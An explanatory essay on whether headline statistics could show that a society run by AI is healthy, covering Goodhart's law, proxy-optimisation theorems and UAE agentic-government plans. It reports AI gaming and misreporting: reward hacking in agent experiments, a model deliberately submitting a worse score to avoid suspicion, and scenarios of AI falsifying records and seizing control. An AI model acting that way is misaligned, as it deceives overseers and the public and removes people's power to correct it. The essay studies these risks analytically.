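# Can aggregate social indicators certify a society governed by AI?

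## What would it take for statistics to certify a society run by AI?

Governments, journalists and voters judge how a country is doing largely by a few statistics: gross domestic product (GDP, the market value of what the country produces in a year), the crime rate, total greenhouse gas emissions and average life satisfaction in surveys. Each is an *aggregate indicator*, one number that sums up a whole population. Several governments have begun to hand parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers who study AI risk have asked what would happen if governments handed over most of it. Suppose that happened, and afterwards crime and emissions fell, GDP grew and people reported that they were satisfied. Would those figures show that nothing terrible was happening?

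The answer depends on what counts as terrible, and on how the same figures would look if it were happening.

### AI-run orders and quiet catastrophes

An *AI-run order* is a society in which AI systems make or shape most decisions of government, whether or not humans hold the formal offices. For example, a country is an AI-run order if its ministers sign what AI systems draft because nobody in the ministry can check the drafts any longer.

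A *quiet catastrophe* is a grave and widespread violation of people's rights, or a permanent loss of their power to correct their government, that does not show up in the headline figures. The two can occur together, but the statistics miss them for different reasons.

Rights violations affect only some people. A state might imprison members of a minority without trial, or cut sick people off from benefits the law owes them, while life keeps improving for everyone else. The victims could in principle be found and counted, but they are few compared with the population the indicator covers.

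Losing the power to correct a society's course affects everyone in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or ruin civilisation, describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful influence over where their civilisation is going. To meet the paper's definition, they must also have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining that influence. The paper rates human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and distinguishes a low score today from a high probability of permanent loss, since a population with little influence now might still recover it. It also acknowledges that the scale does not specify how influence is spread among people, and that deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a moral judgement.

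None of the headline indicators measures people's power to correct their government. That power depends on what would happen if they tried to correct it by voting the ministers out, suing, going on strike or switching a system off. In a year when nobody tries, GDP and the crime rate can be the same whether or not an attempt would have worked.

### How much good figures can prove

To *certify* a society is to give strong evidence that no catastrophe is under way. Good figures do this only if they would be unlikely in a catastrophe. Statisticians express the point with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two rival hypotheses:

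odds of catastrophe after seeing good figures = odds before × (chance of good figures in a catastrophe ÷ chance of good figures when all is well)

Good figures can be weak evidence that a society is healthy, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a quiet catastrophe is 10% before anyone looks at the figures. A healthy society produces good figures with probability 0.95, and a society in catastrophe produces them with probability 0.90, because the harm hardly touches what the indicators measure. Out of 1,000 such societies, 855 of the 900 healthy ones and 90 of the 100 in catastrophe show good figures. That makes 945 societies with good figures, 90 of them in catastrophe, so seeing good figures lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9.5%.

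If societies suffering a catastrophe show good figures only 10% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged, then 10 of the 100 such societies look fine. The chance that a society with good figures is suffering a catastrophe falls to 10 in 865, or about 1.2%.

| Chance of good figures in a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe after good figures | Chance of catastrophe after bad figures |
|---|---|---|
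| 0.90 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 67% |

The result depends almost entirely on the left-hand column. If every healthy society always produced good figures, the 9.5% would fall only to 9.1%. Adding indicators also helps less than one might hope. Four indicators, each as weak as the one in the top row, lower the chance only to 8.2%, even assuming they fail independently. If one AI system directs crime policy, energy policy and the economy, and perhaps compiles the data as well, four good numbers may provide little more information than one.

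Nobody can look up the numbers in the left-hand column, because no AI has ever run a society and there is no record of how often such a society reported good figures during a catastrophe. The case for a high number rests on theory, on how statistics have behaved under human governments, and on scenarios of how things might go.

### Three ways to prosper on paper

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a slower failure than the stock picture of a hostile machine that takes its makers by surprise. He argued that trial and error works on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner can test a thousand ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whichever ones work, but no quick test shows whether the campaigner has helped Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of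 goal, because it can search through far more strategies than people can but needs a measurable target to do so.

So people give the machines *proxies*, measurable things that stand in for what they really want. Two of Christiano's examples are headline indicators. One can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and one can raise reported life satisfaction without helping anybody to live a good life. His automated police force starts by driving down complaints and making people feel safer. In the end it does so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. (That hard pursuit of a proxy can wreck what the proxy leaves out is also the subject of several theorems.)

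People fix the proxies for a while, but society eventually grows too complicated for unaided human reasoning. The job of improving the measures then goes to AI systems as well, and those systems need a measurable target of their own. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind. Meanwhile, people really do get richer for a time, and educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong. The second half of the essay adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Early on, they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. This scenario ends in a sudden, conspicuous breakdown after years that would seem quiet.

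Christiano told a different story in 2021, in which people are much more careful. AI runs factories, funds and armies that humans no longer understand, so humans judge them by results. After some early failures, they learn to distrust simple results. In one case, a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city and falsify the communications coming out of it so that everything seems fine. People respond sensibly by penalising AI systems for frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and many cameras to monitor every step. This works, and people become healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have. Then the safeguards all fail at once, and no report shows it. The machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres and falsify the records to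 show perfect results, and the humans who would object are dead or powerless.

Christiano did not offer this story as his forecast. It assumes that alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is harder, and society more competent, than he expects. It is still a worse case for certification than the 2019 essay, in which the figures drift from the truth and a sharp enough auditor might notice. In the 2021 story, the figures are accurate until the day the means of measuring fails, which makes them worthless. Accurate figures for this year are therefore poor evidence about next year, when the means of measuring may fail.

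The third scenario, which needs no sabotage, is what Jan Kulveit and colleagues named *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes AI systems outdoing human experts in one field after another while human influence over the main systems of society wears away. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the danger to incentives. A state has much less reason to give its citizens a say once AI can do the work it needed them for. It could also use AI to shape what people read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise in protest. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. In the milder version, "relative disempowerment", the economy could thrive by the usual metrics, with no headline figure falsified, while the part of it that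 people earn and consume shrinks.

### What the sceptics say

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied to Christiano that economists have long studied agents who know more than the people who hire them. Such agents collect "agency rents", extra income they can take because the employer does not see everything they do. But the models in this literature usually assume perfectly rational agents, as clever as an agent can be, and the rents are still modest. Hanson argues it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old king would do worse by choosing a cleverer manager for his kingdom. He thinks anyone who considers AI a special case should explain why.

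That is a fair demand, though Hanson partly answers it himself. He says agents are harder to manage when, among other conditions, neither employers nor rival agents can see what an agent knows and does, and when agents can easily coordinate. A society run by AI might well meet both conditions. If Hanson is right, the 10% in the example is too high, perhaps far too high, but he gives no reason to think that the headline figures would turn bad if a catastrophe did come.

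Other sceptics expect people to notice when a proxy goes wrong, and sometimes people have. When the mathematician George Dantzig used his new optimisation method to plan his own diet, the program prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the program prescribed 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. YouTube first built its recommendation algorithm to maximise clicks, then changed it to learn from what viewers said they valued. But Dantzig saw each diet before he followed it, whereas an AI system that runs a benefits office or a police force acts on its own output, and the officials who might object may see only the summary.

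Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, explains why people might see the problem and still fail to correct it. Governments and companies that give up effective AI fall behind rivals that keep it. Influential people who profit from the systems lobby against restraint. It is also unclear whether things are going badly, because the easily defined metrics are going up. These three pressures cause delay. To explain a permanent loss, Clarke adds two more: society comes to depend on the systems too heavily to function without them, and the systems themselves may resist being changed. His historical parallel is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first, but manipulation, confiscation and war followed.

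Clarke's point about metrics is a reason to worry about certifying a society by its indicators, because good figures may fail to reveal harm and may also remove the political case for investigating it.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's essay, thought that its argument relied mainly on dependence and resistance. He was less sure about one of Clarke's present-day examples, biased algorithms in American policing. He wrote that it is not clear that people would, on reflection, choose higher crime with human bias over lower crime with algorithmic bias. He also pointed out that machine-learning systems are easier to look inside than human brains, so a government that replaced its officials with them one at a time need not become harder to inspect. This second point supports certifying such a government by inspection, but it is not a reason to rely on GDP.

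*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay of August 2025, goes further and questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI could govern better and might increase people's effective control, and that people could deal with problems as they emerge. Some of this is compatible with the definition of a quiet catastrophe. If an AI system governs well and would step aside when people asked it to, they have kept the power to correct their government. But it is hard to tell that system from one that does equally well on every published statistic and would not step aside.

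Carl Shulman raised the objection most relevant to the statistics in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He thinks the in-between world, where society is prosperous but humans are slowly losing control, is unstable. In his view, if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation. If they have already lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control, with robot armies used if necessary. Christiano had granted much of this earlier in the exchange. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected perhaps a year or so between things going wrong and an open takeover.

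If Shulman is right, quiet catastrophes are rare and short, so a society is unlikely to be in one at any given time, but the indicators could still miss one. Many national statistics are annual and appear months after the year they describe. A quiet period of about a year could begin and end between two publications, and the last figures anyone read would have been good.

### How far government by AI has gone

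No country is run by AI today, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced plans to go a long way in that direction. In April 2026, its federal cabinet set out to move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions without a human at each step, and the announcement refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making".

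The rollout has been quick. The first four agents were at work in May, Middle East AI News reported, and in June 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints to build their own. Early phases dealt with transactions such as tax audits and procurement. In August the project moved on to strategy, foresight and policy, at a workshop for more than 100 federal officials with the slogan "Human leads, AI enables" (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). By late November the cabinet had approved a national strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. Its first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). The target of 50% within two years still stood, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). The government also plans to train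 more than 80,000 employees (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026).

Renewing a licence and drafting a criminal code might each count as one operation, so half of operations does not mean half of decisions. The April announcement does not say how the government will count operations. It says the government will judge ministers and directors general on how readily and how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them good reason to want a high count.

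Two other details in the Dubai Media Office announcement matter for certification. The prime minister expects the AI to "evaluate results" as well as run operations. At the same meeting, the cabinet adopted a policy of collecting data once and sharing it among agencies. This spares people from filling in the same form repeatedly, but it also leaves fewer separate records to compare, and finding contradictions between records is one way outsiders catch false figures. The cabinet did define a governance framework for the project in May, the Dubai Media Office reported, so the plan covers more than deployment.

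Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, has its own programme, which Rashid (2026) described in October in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*. The emirate is spending 13 billion dirhams by 2027 to become what it calls an "AI-native" government. Its TAMM app combines more than 1,000 public services, and since October 2025 a feature called AutoGov has renewed licences, paid bills and booked routine health appointments for residents who opt in. This work is clerical, and doctors still make the diagnoses, but the underlying data are extensive. The emirate's health information exchange held 3.5 billion clinical records by August 2025, and its rules let providers share records through the exchange without a patient's written consent.

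When an interviewer asked about trust, Ruba Al Hassan, the official in charge of strategy, answered that the government keeps its promises and gets things done. Rashid adds that 86% of people surveyed in the UAE said they trust their government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries. He could not establish whether patients may refuse AI analysis of their records while still letting doctors use them for treatment.

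## What happens to the things an optimiser is not asked to measure?

The UAE plans to judge its ministers on how fast they adopt AI, which turns a measure of progress into a target. A measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody makes it a target, a tendency now known as *Goodhart's law*. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He was writing about central banks. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how several of them began in the early 1970s to base policy on quantities that had moved in step with inflation, and how in most cases the link then broke.

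If optimisation only makes a measure noisier, good figures become weaker evidence. It is worse for certification if optimisation moves harm from things it measures to things it doesn't, because the figures then improve while something else deteriorates as a result. Several mathematical models describe when to expect this *optimised-away harm*.

### Four ways a target spoils a measure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

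*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scores selects for large errors as well as real merit. Suppose a ministry promotes the ten police chiefs, out of 500, whose districts report the steepest falls in crime. Some of the ten were merely lucky, so on average the group will do less well next year. Every imperfect measure has this effect, but it is fairly harmless, since the ten are probably still better than most. A ministry that knows how noisy its figures are can also adjust the top scores downward. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the easiest form to beat and says to "just use Bayes".

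*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which people observed its link to the goal. Suppose every modest fall in a country's emissions has come from cleaner power stations. If the government infers that lower emissions are always better and demands a 90% cut within a year, it will get that cut by shutting factories and leaving homes unheated. This variant is harder to foresee because the earlier records contain no sign of the change.

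In *causal Goodhart*, the government's own action breaks the link between an indicator and the goal it stands for. An education ministry that lowers the pass mark raises the pass rate without teaching pupils anything more. The central banks' trouble with inflation looks similar, although Manheim and Garrabrant caution that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

*Adversarial Goodhart* needs a second party with goals of its own. In the 2000s the English health service set targets for how long patients waited in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to move staff to emergency care, or kept patients queuing outside in ambulances. Others put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but when a survey asked the patients, only 69% said so. Thomas and Uminsky, who take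 the case from a study by Bevan and Hood, also pass on a rule of thumb from Soviet industry, that a wise factory director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%. (A director who reached 125% could expect a higher target the next year.)

The first three mechanisms can operate even in a perfectly loyal administration. The fourth, adversarial Goodhart, requires someone to game the measure, and until recently AI systems were unlikely to do so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of language models optimised hard against a learned score, set this mechanism aside because its models "are not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". It warned that its results might not hold once models were powerful enough.

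### Why the unmeasured things fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides the standard model of why harm would collect in the unmeasured parts of a society. In the model, a human wants a robot to improve the world. The human cares about a number of the world's *attributes*, and more of each is better. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents with a cost function that rises with every attribute and may not exceed a fixed ceiling. Each attribute also has a *lower bound*, below which it cannot fall. The human cannot write down everything that matters, so the robot gets a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy as far as the ceiling permits.

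They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the world has settled while one omitted attribute, say freedom, is still above its lower bound. Reducing freedom slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged, because the proxy does not count freedom, and releases some resources, because the cost function rises with every attribute. Using those resources to increase something the proxy does count, say income, raises the score. So the supposed final state did not have the highest score, and the robot would not have stopped there.

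The argument assumes that a cut in freedom always releases something useful, though it does not require a robot that dislikes freedom or disobeys. A defender of liberal institutions might well deny that assumption, because people who fear arbitrary arrest start fewer companies, which gives a system that maximises income a reason to protect them from it. But the system would have a reason to protect only as much freedom as income requires, and it would gain nothing by protecting a few thousand prisoners who were never going to start a company.

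Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that the first theorem is unsurprising and that the final state need not be bad. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it is. For any level of value, the set of states that are within the cost ceiling and worth at least that much to the human must be *compact*. In ordinary space, a compact set includes its own edges and does not run off to infinity. Roughly, the condition means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.

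The condition holds if and only if optimising any proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes the human's value down to or below any given level, however low, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true whichever optimisation method the robot uses. The condition is fairly easy to meet. For example, it holds under some technical assumptions when each extra unit of an attribute brings less and less value for the resources it takes.

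Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they put only the first two into the proxy. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair.

### A country with four attributes

An invented example shows how the model would apply to a government. A country has four attributes, which are safety, income, clean air and freedom from arbitrary detention. Each starts at 3, and the value of the country is their sum, 12. When 2 is raised to the power of each attribute, the four results may not add up to more than 40. They add up to 32 at the start, which leaves room for improvement. Each further unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the 40 as the last. If the government could maximise all four together,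 each would reach about 3.3 and the total would be 13.3.

Now suppose an AI system maximises only safety, income and clean air. The result depends on how far it can reduce freedom.

| Situation | Safety, income and clean air (each) | Freedom | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 12.0 |
| Freedom cannot fall below 3 | 3.42 | 3 | 13.2 |
| Freedom can fall to 2 | 3.58 | 2 | 12.8 |
| Freedom can fall to 0 | 3.70 | 0 | 11.1 |
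| Freedom can fall to −10 | 3.74 | −10 | 1.2 |

At first everyone gains, because the system can raise the three measured attributes by spending unused resources and need not reduce freedom. Once those resources run out, it can improve its score only by reducing freedom, and each further reduction brings a smaller gain. When freedom falls from 0 to −10, each measured attribute rises by less than 0.04.

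Anyone who sees only the figures for safety, income and clean air will rank these outcomes in the wrong order. Of the four countries that the system has optimised, the one that has lost the most freedom has the best figures, and the one that has kept its freedom intact has the worst. The previous section described good figures as weak evidence when they are nearly as likely in a catastrophe as in a healthy society. In this example they are more likely in the catastrophe, so an observer who understood the model would worry more as the three figures approached their maximum.

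The numbers are made up, and adding freedom and income as if both were amounts of money is crude. But the wrong ordering follows from the constraint that whatever the system takes from freedom goes to what the indicators measure, so it doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

### How low is the floor?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks the second misses the point in two ways.

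First, it shows less than it seems to. It says that optimisation *would* be disastrous if the lower bounds were low enough, and they might not be. The table contains such a case. When freedom can fall only to 2, the compactness condition holds just as before, yet the country ends up with 12.8, better than where it began. The break-even floor is at about 1. Above that, the lower bound rescues the country from a badly chosen proxy. (Whether a law can serve as such a floor for rights depends on who enforces it.)

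Second, the condition excludes too much. It cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy can still do harm when there is such a limit. When Neth rescales the value function in one of his own examples so that it has a minimum, the optimiser reaches the same bad outcome.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in the best achievable states, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is more demanding. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every achievable state in which that attribute hits its bound is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

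In the example, Minimal Balance holds in the last three rows because freedom is 3.3 in the best achievable state. Actual Balance holds for the floors of 0 and −10 but fails for the floor of 2.

This turns a question about topology into one that people can argue about. Do the headline indicators leave out anything so important that no improvement in safety, income and air quality could make up for losing it entirely? Most people would probably say that freedom from arbitrary detention and the power to remove a government are that important. Someone who disagrees should find the good figures more reassuring.

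Neth also stresses that his version shares a weakness with the original, since all these results are about the long run. They don't establish how quickly the harm arrives, and over a few years optimising the proxy may do only good. So we can't use the theorems to determine whether a country five years into AI government is still in the second row of the table or already approaching the last.

### An index that leaves nothing out

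An obvious reply is to add freedom to the index. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) tested that reply with proxies that include every attribute people care about and are wrong only about the rates at which people would trade one for another.

A proxy that counts every attribute always leads to a state where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. That is some protection, since the system wastes nothing. But there are many such states, and people may hate some of them. Cross and colleagues prove that if people value at least one of these states at or below a given level, then some proxy that counts every attribute will lead to a state they value at or below that level. They imagine an AI system that runs a restaurant using a proxy that counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Under some weightings of the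 two, the system serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

The four-attribute country behaves in the same way. If the AI system gives freedom a tenth of the weight of the other three attributes, with −10 as the floor, freedom ends up at about 0.4 and the total at 11.4, still below the starting total of 12. At a hundredth of the weight, the total is 8.3. At half the weight, it is 13.1, close to the best possible. So a rights component in a national index can help a great deal, but not if its weight is only token.

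Another of their results concerns how well anyone could validate an index. Suppose testers require a proxy to agree closely with human values across almost all possible states of the world. However strictly they define "almost all", some proxy will pass the test and still lead to the worst state. Such a proxy matches human values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst outcome, which it gives the top score. In their toy version, an AI system sets two railway switches. It agrees with its makers about three of the four combinations but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains collide.

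Cross and colleagues concede that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one, and they call the construction in this proof "not particularly natural". A disaster of this kind might therefore be possible in theory and very rare in practice. Even so, the proof rules out inferring safety from close agreement alone, because a strong optimiser searches for the highest score even in places the testers never sampled.

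### Rare but enormous errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a statistical model to study how rare such places would have to be. The measure equals the goal plus an error, and optimising means keeping only the options with the highest measured scores. The outcome depends on the *tails* of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

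Goodhart's law has little effect if the errors follow a bell curve. The correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero among the top scorers, but extremely slowly. If the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the correlation can turn negative, so that past a certain point a higher score goes with a worse result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the first case weak Goodhart and the second strong Goodhart.

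They also give a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be when the tails are heavy. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which is very high for social science, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. An AI system that compares millions of policies and adopts the best-scoring one is selecting far more narrowly than the top 1%.

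In the paper's worst case, the goal falls without limit as the measure rises. This happens when the errors have their heaviest tails where the true situation is worst, so the highest scores come from the worst places. This is a concern for anyone who relies on national statistics, because a government with terrible things to hide has the strongest motive to publish wildly wrong figures.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback produces heavy tails in practice, since an algorithm in use changes the world that supplies its data. They simulated a recommender whose users develop a taste for whatever it shows them, and gave the designers a measure that underestimated this effect. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the best one achieved 56,539 on the true goal, while the one with the highest measured score achieved 986. They do not offer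 this as compelling evidence about real systems.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in a follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation still vanishes but the goal keeps improving. They call this "benign" Goodhart. In a second example, with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. The weight of the tail therefore doesn't determine the outcome on its own. Goodhart's law is a tendency with known exceptions, and nobody has measured which case describes the errors in a country's headline figures.

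### Changing the target in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not conclude that people should give up on proxies. They offer two remedies and then combine them.

One solution is to forbid the robot to touch anything the proxy omits. The second row of the table shows this case, in which freedom stays at 3 and the country gains. The ban would have to cover a large and mostly unknown list of attributes, and they acknowledge that enforcing it robustly will likely remain hard.

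The other approach is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals the human inspects the state of the world, then gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. If the robot might do anything between inspections, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, which yields no benefit. The paper therefore assumes that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it destroys nothing without gain and uses everything it takes from one attribute to increase another.

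The human can then choose attributes by their *sensitivity*, which is roughly how much value the robot would add by putting a little more of the resource into that attribute. If the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes, a higher score means a better world, at least for small changes. Before the world changes too much, the human recalculates the sensitivities and updates the proxy.

In the four-attribute country, all four sensitivities are equal at the start. Once safety, income and clean air have risen to 3.42, a unit of resource adds a third more value if it goes to freedom than if it goes to one of the other three. The government should add freedom to the proxy at that point. If it waits until freedom has fallen to 0, the same unit adds thirteen times as much value there as elsewhere.

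Combining both remedies gives an even stronger guarantee. When the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves the others unchanged, the world converges to the best achievable state.

Neth objects that to know freedom has become the most sensitive attribute, the human must be able to measure freedom and know what it is worth, and people use proxies because they often can't do that. He suggests a more modest policy, "chill optimization", in which people pursue the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and try to build a better one. They need only be able to tell whether things are improving. But harm may appear late or have another cause, and the policy also depends on the AI system letting people stop it.

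The original guarantee also requires that the robot not change the world too quickly for humans to react, and that it not obstruct their attempts to adjust its proxy. An AI-run order could easily break both conditions. Under one half of its definition, a quiet catastrophe is a permanent loss of the power to make such corrections. Updating the proxy can therefore protect a society against many kinds of omission, but it cannot protect the ability to update. If the proxy omits that ability, the first theorem applies to it too.

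(How well rotating measures work against a system that expects them is a practical matter for later.)

### Do real AI systems game their measures?

The theorems assume an optimiser that will take any route to a higher score. Real AI systems learn from human writing and feedback, and many refuse to do things that would raise their scores, so how closely they resemble the robot in the model is an empirical question. The closest behaviour to the robot's that researchers can observe in the laboratory is *reward hacking*, where an AI system scores well on its measure without doing the intended task.

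*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem and tests to check its code, but one test was wrong and every correct program failed it. An agent could therefore pass all the tests only by cheating, which meant writing code to fit them. The instructions forbade this and told agents to abort and explain if they could not finish the task.

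Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this higher rate to a sentence telling the teams that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When he gave lone agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not see it.

Cheating also spread between agents. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but mainly if they came before a verdict. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared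 with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the rest.

However, Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Reward hacking therefore varies with the model and the setting. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival OpenAI model did.

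The experiments show that testing one AI system by itself can give a poor idea of how it will behave among others. A government that tested its agents one at a time would therefore not know how a whole administration of them would treat its targets. But the experiments don't justify comparing the teams to ministries, or the shared record to a civil service that learns what it can get away with. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. No agent had citizens to harm, and nobody measured whether agents would drive down something valuable to raise a score.

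Vaid's agents showed what they would do when a test was wrong, but it is harder to tell why an AI system behaves well when the test is right. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is to score well with its *grader*, the automated process that scores it in training, act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. We can't distinguish the two models by their scores, which is the same problem we have with headline figures for a whole society.

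*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies were then given a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model acts on its developers' wishes, both copies should do what the leadership prefers, whereas if it seeks a high score, both should do what the grader rewards.

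They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the model became much more responsive to the grader as training went on. They also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

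Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same behaviour in other recent models. The example most relevant to readers of official statistics comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. A model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Soviet director who stopped at 105% had a different motive, but both results were chosen for their effect on the reader. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial strategies aside for a reason that no longer holds.

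These results do not show that the models people use today would favour a grader over the public. The o3 versions had no safety training, the tasks were mostly coding, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Applying the results to a tax office or a police force also requires assuming that a system in charge of one would treat the published indicators as its grader, which nobody has tested. The experimenters could compare what the grader rewarded with what the developers wanted only because they had written both into the documents. The same method would be difficult to use with a government, which can publish its targets but has no complete statement of what its citizens want.

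## How much harm can a true average hide?

Even if every survey answer is honest, every record is accurate and the statistical office adds everything up correctly, an average can stay the same or improve after a government has done something terrible to some of its people. These three conditions are assumed from here on. Whether people who fear their government answer surveys honestly is a separate problem, discussed later.

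### When the victims are few

Suppose people rate their lives from 0 to 10 and the national average is 6. The government then secretly detains 1% of the population. The detainees had been about as satisfied as everyone else, and their ratings fall to 1. If the survey still reaches them, the new average is 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1 = 5.95, a fall of 0.05.

The average falls by the share of people harmed multiplied by how much each of them loses. Nobody can lose more than ten points on this scale, so harm to 1% of the population cannot lower the average by more than 0.1.

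An ordinary survey would not detect the fall. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2 (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), a random sample of 1,000 people has a standard error of 2 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.063, which is roughly how far the survey's result would differ from the true average by chance. The difference between this year's survey and last year's includes chance error from both, so its standard error is about 0.09. The standard deviation would be little help either, since it rises only from 2 to about 2.05.

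A much larger survey could measure the fall precisely, but a bad winter or a rise in rents might lower the average by the same amount. If the other 99% each became 0.051 points happier, the average would return to 6. An optimiser like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's would spend whatever the detentions saved on producing that gain.

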